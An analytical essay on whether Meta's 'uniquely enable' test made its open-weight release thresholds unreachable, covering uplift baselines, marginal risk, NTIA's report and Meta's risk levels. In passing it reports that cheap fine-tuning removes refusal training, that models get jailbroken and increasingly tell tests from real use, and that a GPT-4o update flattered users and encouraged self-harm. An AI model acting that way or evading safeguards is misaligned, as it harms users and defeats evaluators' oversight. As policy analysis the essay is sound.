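# Whether Meta's "uniquely enable" test made its open-weight release thresholds unreachable

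## Open weights, safety frameworks and the choice of a baseline

Meta has released many of its AI models, under the name Llama, for anyone to download. In February 2025 it issued its Frontier AI Framework, a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or to keep developing. A model reached "critical", the highest of the framework's three risk levels, only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research nonprofit's comparison of such rules, reproduces the passage. One of the scenarios is a well-resourced group of experts producing a high-impact biological agent.

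Critics said that no model could meet the "uniquely enable" test, because a model may supply only part of the help an attacker needs and a similar model may already be available. Defenders said that a company should count only the risk that a release adds. Much of the disagreement is about what to compare a new model with, which matters more than usual here because Meta was writing rules for models whose weights it might release openly. Meta changed the test's wording in April 2026.

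### Releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful outputs. Many developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model through a website or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without their training code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

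Open release has real benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university that could never afford that can still study a model somebody else has published. Users can also keep sensitive data on their own machines.

The drawback is that no developer can take the model back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which deters casual users, but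 anyone who has kept the file can pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable models, fits on a USB stick.

Publication also weakens the usual safeguards. A company that hosts its own model can use separate programs to filter requests and answers, monitor use for abuse, and close accounts. People who run a downloaded copy can leave out the filters, and the developer can't see what they do. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, can remove it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten hostile examples was enough to do this and cost less than $0.20.

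The researchers in that experiment broke the safeguards of a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as well as an open one, Llama 2. They reached the closed model through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells. *The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes that restricting downloads doesn't fix the deeper weakness. It is right that any company that lets customers fine-tune its model has this problem, but the customer never holds a copy. The company can still inspect the customer's use, revoke the account or withdraw the service, none of which is possible after a download.

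Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive fine-tuning. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Keeping texts about biological hazards out of the training data worked more than ten times better than defences added afterwards, but a user can still give the model the missing texts along with a question.

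Most people have neither the skill nor the wish to do any of this, but they don't need the skill if someone else publishes an altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The danger is narrower for the very largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that few malicious actors have the considerable computing power and expertise needed to run and fine-tune them.

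A developer of open weights therefore has to decide before release and judge the most dangerous version that others could make from the weights, even if the version it releases behaves safely. Tse and colleagues also conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because the safeguards around a hosted model reduce the risk. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, so the proposal would apply to their own employer.

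### The Seoul commitments and what a threshold does

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists Meta among them, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four more companies joined later. Under these voluntary commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework before a further summit in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a company's own rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Meta's framework of February 2025 is one of these documents.

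*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, archived by AGORA (2024), centres on thresholds. Each company promised to set out the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company mitigates it, explain how it chose that threshold, and give specific examples of situations beyond it. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

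The companies kept wide freedom over how to define a threshold. They could base it on what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The text includes one check on vagueness, a provision that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. It has no rule about what to compare the model with.

Most companies chose capability thresholds. A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold directly limits how much risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that a company can work out its capability thresholds from a risk threshold.

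Whichever kind of threshold a company picks, crossing it triggers a response. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the frameworks as nested if-then commitments, in which a company takes specified steps if tests show that a model has crossed a given threshold. Crossing a lower threshold might lead the company to limit access to verified users, while crossing a higher one might lead it to withhold the model from the public. METR counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine of these frameworks contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

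The value of the promise therefore depends on where the company sets the threshold. If no model can reach it, the company can keep its promise without ever withholding a model. The threshold matters even more for an open-weight developer, because it can only have an effect before the developer releases the weights.

### Uplift and its baselines

To determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, a company has to measure how much the model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. This improvement is usually called uplift. The baseline is whatever the person would have had otherwise, which might be no AI at all, an internet connection, the tools that existed on a fixed date or the AI models already available.

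The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses a threshold, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that people who attempt a dangerous laboratory task succeed 2% of the time without AI, 10% of the time with existing models, and 11% of the time with a new model. The new model's uplift is 9 percentage points compared with no AI and 1 point compared with existing models. If a company had set its threshold at 5 points of uplift, the new model would cross it if the baseline were no AI, but would stay well below it if the baseline were existing models.

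Researchers usually measure uplift with a controlled trial in which one group works on the task with the model and another works without it. "Without the model" doesn't specify the baseline, because the second group may or may not have a search engine or an older model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers stop using the bare label "human uplift study" and name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual, which is the alternative they compare the system with.

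The published baselines differ. OpenAI's framework, in its rule on biological and chemical weapons, measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's uses a baseline without generative AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another company's framework, which requires "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools and leaves "material" undefined. In the invented example, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's baselines would give a figure near 9 points, while the other company's would give one near 1 point, at least if "tools" includes AI models.

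Research papers also differ in their choice of baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses the risk that would exist if the developer did not deploy its new assistant, and subtracts that from the risk once the assistant is in use. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies of weapons and cyberattacks have typically compared a model with internet searches, but a study of what a particular release adds might do better to compare it with other language models.

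Marginal risk, the term at the centre of the dispute, is the risk that a release adds to what existing technology, including other models, already makes possible. Absolute risk is the total risk people face after the release, including the risk from existing technology. Both depend on how many people try to cause harm and how much damage each success does, as well as on the success rate. If there were 100 attempts a year in the example, the absolute risk after the release would be 11 successful attempts a year and the marginal risk would be one, provided the number of attempts stayed the same. But a powerful model that anyone can download and run unobserved might lead more people to try, and the one-point increase in the success rate would then understate the risk the release had added.

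A limit on absolute risk and a limit on marginal risk can lead to opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose a company would tolerate no more than eight successful attempts a year, existing models have already raised the number to ten, and a new model would add one more. Under the absolute limit, the company should withhold the model. A company that considers only marginal risk may well decide to publish, on the grounds that withholding the model would prevent only one success and not the other ten.

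Marginal risk is also hard to measure. A trial needs a little over 100 people in each group to detect a difference between success rates of 2% and 11%, but nearly 15,000 in each to detect one between 10% and 11%, by the standard formula (at a 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). No company is likely to run a laboratory trial that large, so a judgement that a model adds little over its rivals will rest on weaker evidence, such as scores on written tests. Tse and colleagues, who favour the comparison, concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Zhang adds that such comparisons need baselines shared across evaluators, which are often difficult to establish.

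The choice of baseline matters more because new models are seldom far ahead of all others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, and several companies compete at each level. A developer about to publish its weights can usually point to another model that does nearly as well.

Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" raises two questions about the baseline. The first is whether a model that gives only partial help can reach the threshold. In the example, attackers succeed 2% of the time without AI, so no model is strictly necessary for an attack, but the new model raises their success rate more than fivefold, to 11%. The second is whether any model can reach the threshold once a comparable one exists. Existing models already raise the rate to 10%, and if one of them had raised it to 11%, the new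 model would add nothing.

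## 2023 to 2024: the case for judging open models by the risk they add

The argument for judging open models by their marginal risk developed in 2023, after problems with two releases. In August 2022 Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Users quickly got around its filters and produced pornography, some of it resembling real people who had not consented. In March 2023 Meta let researchers download its first LLaMA language models under a non-commercial licence. Someone soon leaked the weights, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to raise concerns about how the company had released them. Researchers also warned that open models could help people run scams, spread disinformation or build biological weapons.

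Some academics thought these warnings didn't compare open models with the alternatives. In December 2023 Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others published a policy brief on governing open models. The brief's main advice was to consider the risk of open models relative to closed models or older technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI. Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a method. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics. Others worked for Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, all of which publish or host open models or software.

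### Six steps for finding the added risk

The method comes from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before they judge its defences. It deals with one form of misuse at a time. For phishing, in which scammers send emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes how scammers would use an open model and what resources they have, since a lone fraudster and a state agency work differently.
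2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much damage phishing does without open models.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. If a filter stops the email whether a person or a model wrote it, the model has added little.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Open models may help here, for instance by improving the filters.
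6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adapt.

A model can therefore look dangerous at step 1 but turn out to add almost no risk at step 4. For example, Kapoor and colleagues observe that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. They cite two studies from early 2024 that found a language model did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet.

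Under this method, an analyst can compare an open release with the world as it is or with a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model through an API. An analyst who uses the API as the baseline has to check how well its safeguards work, because users can sometimes get around those too.

### What earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material.

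The studies most often lacked comparisons with existing risks and defences. A 2023 study by Gopal and others argued that open models could let untrained people obtain and create pandemic pathogens. It described the threat clearly, but did not compare the models with information already on the internet or examine how easily users could get the same help from a closed model by defeating its safeguards. It also left out existing controls on the purchase of raw materials. A study of disinformation estimated how much models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but not the cost of distributing it through fake accounts that moderators keep trying to remove. Kapoor and colleagues think distribution is probably the larger expense. A phishing study did not analyse how AI-written emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

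None of this shows that the risks were small. Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study may still be sound, but does not by itself demonstrate an increase in risk. The distinction matters if a company adopts the method as a release rule. A reader who finds the evidence incomplete can suspend judgement, but a company has to either release the model or withhold it. If it releases models whenever nobody has demonstrated added risk, it will treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

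The paper also examined two cases and reached opposite conclusions. For software that automatically finds security flaws, it judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the models too. ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2, an open one, both spotted the same flaw in a piece of code, and a company hosting a model can't easily tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's. This judgement applied to the models of early 2024. It assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

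The authors judged that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of sexual images being made without the subject's consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, and a Telegram bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them. But users could fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, people without technical skill could then use the result, and many of the models ran on an iPhone or a laptop. A test that counted only harms nobody could cause without the new model would have missed this added risk, because older tools already allowed the same abuse.

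Kapoor and colleagues did not present the method as a complete way of deciding whether to release a model. It has no procedure for weighing added risk against added benefit, and it can't be used to assess dangers nobody has thought of.

### NTIA's three conditions

The US government took up the same idea. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332.

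In its response, Meta (2024) acknowledged "a risk/reward tradeoff" in any approach to releasing AI and said it was not dogmatic about open source. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that supports open AI development, asked for regulation based on independent research into reliable ways to assess marginal risk. Commenters generally agreed that marginal risk was the right approach.

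The agency's report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published that July, counts a risk as marginal only if three conditions hold. Open-weight models must pose more of the risk than similar closed-weight models. Advanced models must pose more of it than smaller models or other technologies such as search engines. And future open models must add to the risk from those whose weights are already public.

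NTIA justified the last condition by arguing that government restrictions work best on models that developers have not yet published. The agency considered the condition most relevant to policies that would restrict publication.

NTIA's report also used marginal risk to avoid rules that treated open models more strictly than closed ones with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The report cautions that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. NTIA wanted developers and governments to manage the risks of both open and closed models. A regulator can treat two equally dangerous models equally by restricting both, so a company can't justify releasing an open model merely by showing that a closed one is as dangerous.

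Based on the evidence available in July 2024, NTIA recommended no restrictions on open weights. It found that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources on the internet. But it did not rule out restrictions in the future. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might not be able to prove that a model is too dangerous to publish until after it is published.

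The agency's answer was to watch the best closed models for early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities months or years later. It called that interval the "policymaking runway". A government that saw a dangerous ability appear in a closed model would have that long to act before the ability appeared in an open one.

An appendix shows how officials might use such warnings. It sorts cases by how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, and by how hard the materials are to get. In its example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from an unregulated supplier, the government should consider restricting either the materials or that class of models. Experts would weigh how much the model helps, but it would not have to be the only one that could give that help. NTIA offered the example as an illustration,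 not a proposed threshold.

### Four arguments and what they assume

Defenders of marginal risk have several reasons for it, and these support different rules.

The simplest argument is that withholding a model prevents nothing if attackers can get an equivalent one. This argument is strongest when the equivalent is also an open-weight model, since nobody can take that one back either, and weaker when the equivalent runs on a company's servers. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the only existing model is a hosted one that raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 10%, and that its developer detects half of the attackers and cuts them off before they get any help. Those attackers still succeed only 2% of the time, so the average success rate is 6%. An open model with the same abilities would raise the rate to 10% for everyone. It would add 4 percentage points, even though the two models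 would score the same on a capability test. A real company might catch far fewer than half of attackers, which is why Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to examine the safeguards. But the gap can widen later if the company improves its filters.

Another argument is that a rule with no baseline would be absurd, because search engines and biology textbooks would fail it too. That is a good reason to have a baseline, but not a reason to choose a particular one. A company could exempt textbooks by using the internet or the tools of 2021 as the baseline, without also comparing its model with other AI models. The argument also assumes that a book can substitute for a model, which depends on the help an attacker needs. A textbook may contain the same facts, but a reader can't ask it what went wrong in a failed experiment. Neither textbooks nor model weights can be recalled once published, but users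 can keep improving a model with new data and tools.

Withholding a model also means giving up its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues listed greater competition, faster innovation, better access for scientists, more transparency and more people having a say in how models behave. NTIA said that restrictions could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, and that the risks would remain if those countries kept publishing models. Meta argued that the United States would benefit for decades if developers around the world built on American models.

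However, substitutes reduce these benefits as well as the risks, and NTIA applied its three conditions to both. A company that says its model adds little danger because a similar one is available has to accept that researchers and businesses could use the similar one too. The size of the economic benefits is also uncertain, and Kapoor and colleagues call it largely undocumented. Irreversibility favours caution, because a company that waits six months loses six months of benefits and can still publish, but it can't withdraw the model once it has published it.

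Developers also have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it first, then more people gained access, including through an API, and the full weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete.

The remaining argument is that a dual-use ability, one with both harmful and legitimate uses, is poor evidence of harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or developers fix them. With biological or chemical weapons, knowledge may not be the main obstacle. NTIA points out that somebody still has to produce the pathogen or chemical, which takes expertise, equipment and materials. A company that withheld every model with a worrying ability would withhold many that do more good than harm.

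This is true as long as the other obstacles hold. NTIA suggests that evaluators check whether a model can find ways to make a weapon from more easily available materials. If it can, an attacker no longer needs the materials that were supposed to be hard to get. An obstacle may also disappear after the release, for example because laboratory equipment becomes cheaper. The argument gives companies a reason to examine the whole route from a model to a disaster, but it doesn't justify ignoring a model's help because a rival's model offers the same.

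So only the argument about equivalents justifies using other AI models as the baseline, and it fully applies only when those models are also open.

### The argument in 2026

Tse and colleagues still defend the comparison in their 2026 framework for open-weight releases. They write that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities people can already get cheaply elsewhere. They use the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model more capable than the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release. One that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only a simplified evaluation and industry self-governance.

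They also admit that a release-day comparison can't establish how much harm a model will do later. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that works through problems step by step. If such a model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its refusals), its better reasoning makes misuse more practical. Testing has also become harder because leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever the training data, the model's tools or the manner of release changes materially. They also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

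Their framework combines comparison with "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and cyberattacks. If a model crosses one, the developer must suspend or postpone its release until it re-evaluates the model. The framework's table of release decisions has no exception for a model whose equivalent is already available. For other models, developers weigh the added risk against the added benefit. This use of marginal risk is more cautious than a rule that lets only added risk stop a release.

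### Why outcome-based thresholds appealed to developers

The argument about dual-use abilities also favours outcome-based thresholds, which start from a harm that a company wants to prevent and describe scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* explains the appeal of this approach. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the brief on 7 February 2025, four days after Meta announced its own framework. Meta's framework is the only example of the approach that the brief cites.

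The forum saw problems with the alternatives. Companies can easily measure the computing power used to train a model, but a model trained with little of it may still be dangerous. A risk threshold would be more direct, but AI developers have no data comparable to the long records of aircraft failures that let aviation regulators set such thresholds. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, but they can miss how people would use a system.

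Outcome-based thresholds looked like a promising compromise. A company can keep the same scenarios as its models change, and a model doesn't cross the threshold merely by being good at biology. That is a considerable advantage for a company that wants to publish general-purpose models. But realistic and comprehensive scenarios are hard to define and evaluate, as the forum acknowledged in a second brief, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

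The February brief describes the assessment as a test of whether a model "could uniquely enable a threat scenario". Outcome-based thresholds don't have to require uniqueness, though. In the May brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing how much a model would enable someone to carry out a scenario, with risk levels that rise in proportion to the model's usefulness. By that description, a model that helped a great deal could reach a high level even if help was available elsewhere.

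The forum reported in the same brief that companies mostly based their biosafety thresholds on slight variations of one question, whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or use a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The forum conceded that "significantly" leaves much to each developer's judgement. It listed Meta's framework among the variations, although Meta reserved its "critical" level for models that uniquely enabled a scenario.

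## February 2025: what Meta's rule says

Meta's framework has two limits, and "uniquely enable" defines only one. Meta (2025) promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a threat scenario, unless it could reduce the risk. It also promised not to release a model that gives "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario. The limit on release matters more for open weights, and it can apply to a model that doesn't uniquely enable the scenario.

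Meta published the document on 3 February 2025. The policy archive AGORA keeps an unofficial copy with the same date, labelled "Version 1.1". There may have been a version 1.0, but there is no sign that its test was worded differently. The change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the document in April 2026, lists only one earlier version, dated 3 February 2025. The "uniquely enable" passage that METR quoted in March 2025 from page 4 of Meta's PDF matches AGORA's copy word for word.

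### The three levels

| Level | What the model would do | Meta's response | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, with a risk that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned deployment | Stop development | A small number of experts |
| High | Give significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
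| Moderate | Give no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release plan |

To publish a model's weights, Meta therefore has to classify the model as moderate risk, either because it gives little uplift or because safeguards have reduced the risk. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* correctly reported that a "high" model must stay unreleased. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, a critique from an advocacy group, mistakenly treated "uniquely" as a condition for meeting Meta's risk thresholds in general. The mistake is easy to make because Meta introduces all its thresholds with the phrase "uniquely enable" and explains only two sentences later that high and moderate depend on uplift.

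Meta can also avoid the critical level by changing how it deploys a model, because the level applies only if Meta can't mitigate the risk in the deployment it proposes. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post from the time of the launch, pointed out that Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or safeguards strict enough to make the model much less useful. A model too dangerous to publish might be acceptable behind a heavily filtered API. The post's author thought Meta was mainly saying that it wouldn't publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities. A commenter welcomed the framework as a stronger commitment than they had expected from Meta.

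"Stop development" begins as a pause. During it, Meta tries to reduce the risk to moderate and investigates whether any other barrier would prevent the threat scenario from leading to a catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds new scenarios to the framework and reassesses the model, which can then move down to high. Meta could then resume development but not release the model. While a model is rated critical, Meta promises to protect it from theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

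The ban on releasing high-risk models covers more than published weights. In its appendix, Meta counts running a model inside its own products as a form of release, called closed deployment. The table also limits access to a high-risk model to a core research team, so Meta's users shouldn't get it until the company has reduced the risk. Elsewhere, Meta says only that it will not release such a model "externally", which on its own might allow a chatbot in WhatsApp.

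Meta's ban on releasing high-risk models is better read as having no exceptions, since Meta states it twice without giving any. But the framework also says Meta will consider both risks and benefits when deciding how to develop and release any model below critical, which includes high-risk models. That sentence could be read to allow the release of a high-risk model if its benefits were large enough.

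The release bar also depends on a baseline. In Meta's definition of an uplift study, the control group has only existing resources, such as "textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Meta doesn't say that every judgement of uplift must use this comparison, but if every judgement does, other companies' models affect the release bar as well as the critical level. Anthropic's rule on weapons, which METR reproduces, uses a fixed baseline instead. It compares what attackers with basic scientific training could achieve using the model, given funding and up to a year, to what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023.

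### Outcomes and threat scenarios

All three levels refer to threat scenarios, which Meta worked out from a list of outcomes it wanted to prevent. Meta chose this starting point to "avoid over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone" and to avoid holding back useful models that pose no catastrophic risk. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which announced the framework, also made a political case for open release, calling it "essential" to American leadership in technology, economic growth and national security.

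These are reasons to judge models by scenarios, but they don't explain why the critical level requires uniqueness. The framework's main text gives no separate reason for that requirement.

The list has six outcomes:

- an automated attack that compromises a well-protected corporate network from start to finish
- automated discovery and exploitation of serious, previously unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them
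- widespread economic damage from long-running scams carried out at scale
- the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill
- the spread of high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, to highly skilled people
- the development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities by highly skilled people

Meta attached one or two threat scenarios to each outcome, eight in all. Many specify the attacker's skill and resources, or the cost of the attack. The three cyber scenarios, for example, involve doing the job for significantly less than criminals charge on the black market, although two also allow for doing it in a short time. The scenario for new biological weapons requires only that a well-resourced group can "meaningfully accelerate" their development. According to the forum post, the bar for the cyber outcomes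 is very high.

An outcome had to meet four conditions to be on the list:

- **Plausible.** Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate at least one threat scenario along it.
- **Catastrophic.** The harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome, as described, with existing tools and resources.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People would feel the effects immediately, or there would be no feasible way to prevent or repair them.

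A known weapon can still count as "net new", because "as described" includes the scale of the harm, the type of attacker and the cost. States have made chemical weapons for more than a century, but a small group with little training generally can't, and Meta's list includes the scenario in which such a group can. The word "currently" also means that an outcome may stop qualifying, and Meta reserved the right to remove outcomes and scenarios that no longer meet its conditions.

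Meta has to judge separately whether an outcome meets the conditions and whether a particular model would "uniquely enable" it. An outcome can be net new because no existing tool makes it possible, yet the model may give no help with it.

Meta's list is narrower than some other developers' lists. METR's comparison shows that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as AI systems that automate AI research. Meta considered automated research only as something that might make a model more capable of causing the outcomes on its list.

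### What "uniquely enable" means

In the appendix, Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". It then adds a different test, that a model is critical if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Several things can be essential to the same outcome. A biological weapon, for example, might require knowledge, materials and a laboratory. Under the added test, a model is critical if the scenario would not occur with that model missing and everything else, including other AI models, still in place. Taken literally, this also excludes a model that only makes the scenario more likely.

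Meta describes its tests inconsistently, sometimes asking whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and sometimes only whether it would "enable" one.

The difference matters because it affects whether a conclusion Meta draws from the test is correct. Each threat scenario is meant to describe an essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta writes that if a model doesn't uniquely enable that part, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe, because the essential part is still a barrier. This is correct if the model can't help anyone complete that part. But a model may also fail the test because something else can do the same job. In that case the part has already stopped being a barrier, and Meta's conclusion doesn't follow.

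The definitions also leave a gap between critical and high. Suppose a skilled group has a 2% chance of carrying out a threat scenario by itself and a 40% chance with a new model. The scenario could occur without the model, so the model isn't critical on a literal reading. It doesn't fit the definition of high either, because that covers only models that do not enable anyone to carry out a scenario, and the uplift is too large for moderate. The model should probably be classed as high, since Meta elsewhere describes that level simply as significant uplift and says it will not release such a model.

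A comment on the forum post raised the opposite problem, that the "critical" level might cover too much. An outcome is net new only for a certain attacker, scale and cost, so the commenter argued that any saving of time or money "uniquely enables" the scenario within some budget. If so, a model that seems to deserve a "high" rating should be rated "critical".

This argument goes too far where Meta defines a scenario precisely. A model that cuts the cost of an attack, but not to the level in the scenario, provides uplift without enabling the scenario. The argument is stronger where the terms are vague. For example, Meta gives no figure for "significantly less" than the black-market price, so a small change in what counts as significant could move a model from high to critical. The difficulty of reaching the critical level therefore depends on both the word "uniquely" and how narrowly Meta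 describes each scenario.

### From reference class to decision

The assessment starts when Meta plans a model. Staff estimate what the model will be able to do, how people will use it and how much computing power it will need. They then choose a reference class, a group of comparable models from Meta and other developers, which they use to track the new model's progress and decide what tests and safeguards it may need. If they expect the model to go well beyond existing ones, they also hold a threat-modelling exercise, in which specialists work out how attackers might misuse it.

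Meta uses the reference class to guide testing. Comparable models affect a model's rating through the definitions of uniqueness and uplift. No step in Meta's procedure rates a model moderate simply because its reference class contains an equally capable one.

Evaluators first test an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities of each threat scenario, in what Meta calls an "absence validation test". For an attack on a corporate network, one such capability is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. If the model performs too poorly to enable any scenario, training continues and staff keep monitoring its progress. If the model has all the enabling capabilities for a scenario, Meta tests whether it would enable someone to carry out that scenario.

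Evaluators can also order more detailed tests, including uplift studies, to decide whether a model's risk is high or moderate. Meta usually repeats its evaluations towards the end of training, but it set no fixed schedule. METR listed nine companies whose policies covered the timing or frequency of evaluations, and Meta was not among them.

The tests are supposed to reflect how Meta plans to release the model. Evaluators give the model software that an attacker might use to make it more effective. They may also consider practical obstacles, such as the cost of computing power or difficulty getting restricted materials and laboratory space. This is a sensible way to find out whether a capability could lead to harm, but Meta refers to tools in "the current ecosystem", and people can connect a downloaded model to better tools for years after its release.

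Meta then applies mitigations such as fine-tuning, misuse filters, checks against sanctions lists, blocking by location and staged release. Few of these still work once people have downloaded the weights, so they do little to lower an open-weight model's risk from high to moderate.

Research and product teams review the residual risk (the risk that remains after mitigation) and bring in reviewers from other fields if necessary. A senior leadership team then makes the final decision, either approving the release or asking for more tests, information or safeguards.

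Experts weigh the evidence on a model's capabilities and uplift, with no fixed number deciding the rating. Senior decision-makers approve the final judgement on uplift. Meta says in a footnote that the science of evaluation is not yet good enough to provide "definitive quantitative metrics for uplift" or to set a score at which a model has the capabilities for a threat scenario.

The admission is reasonable, because a trial would need many people to detect a small difference between models. But the release bar depends on whether uplift is "significant", and without a definition they can apply, outsiders couldn't judge that even if they had all of Meta's test results. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

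Meta also didn't name the executives who would make this judgement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* checked twelve companies' frameworks for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic's described a similar role in detail, those of G42, Cohere and Microsoft briefly mentioned a related one, and Meta's mentioned neither.

### Llama 4 under the framework

Meta's main open release under these rules was Llama 4, in April 2025. The company does not appear to have published a critical, high or moderate rating for it.

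The model card, a document describing the model and its testing, does discuss dangerous uses. ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' terms, quotes a passage in which Meta says it paid particular attention to three "critical risk areas": help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive materials; child safety; and cyberattacks. "Critical" here describes the subject, not a rating under the framework. Meta also said it had worked with experts and conducted red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model.

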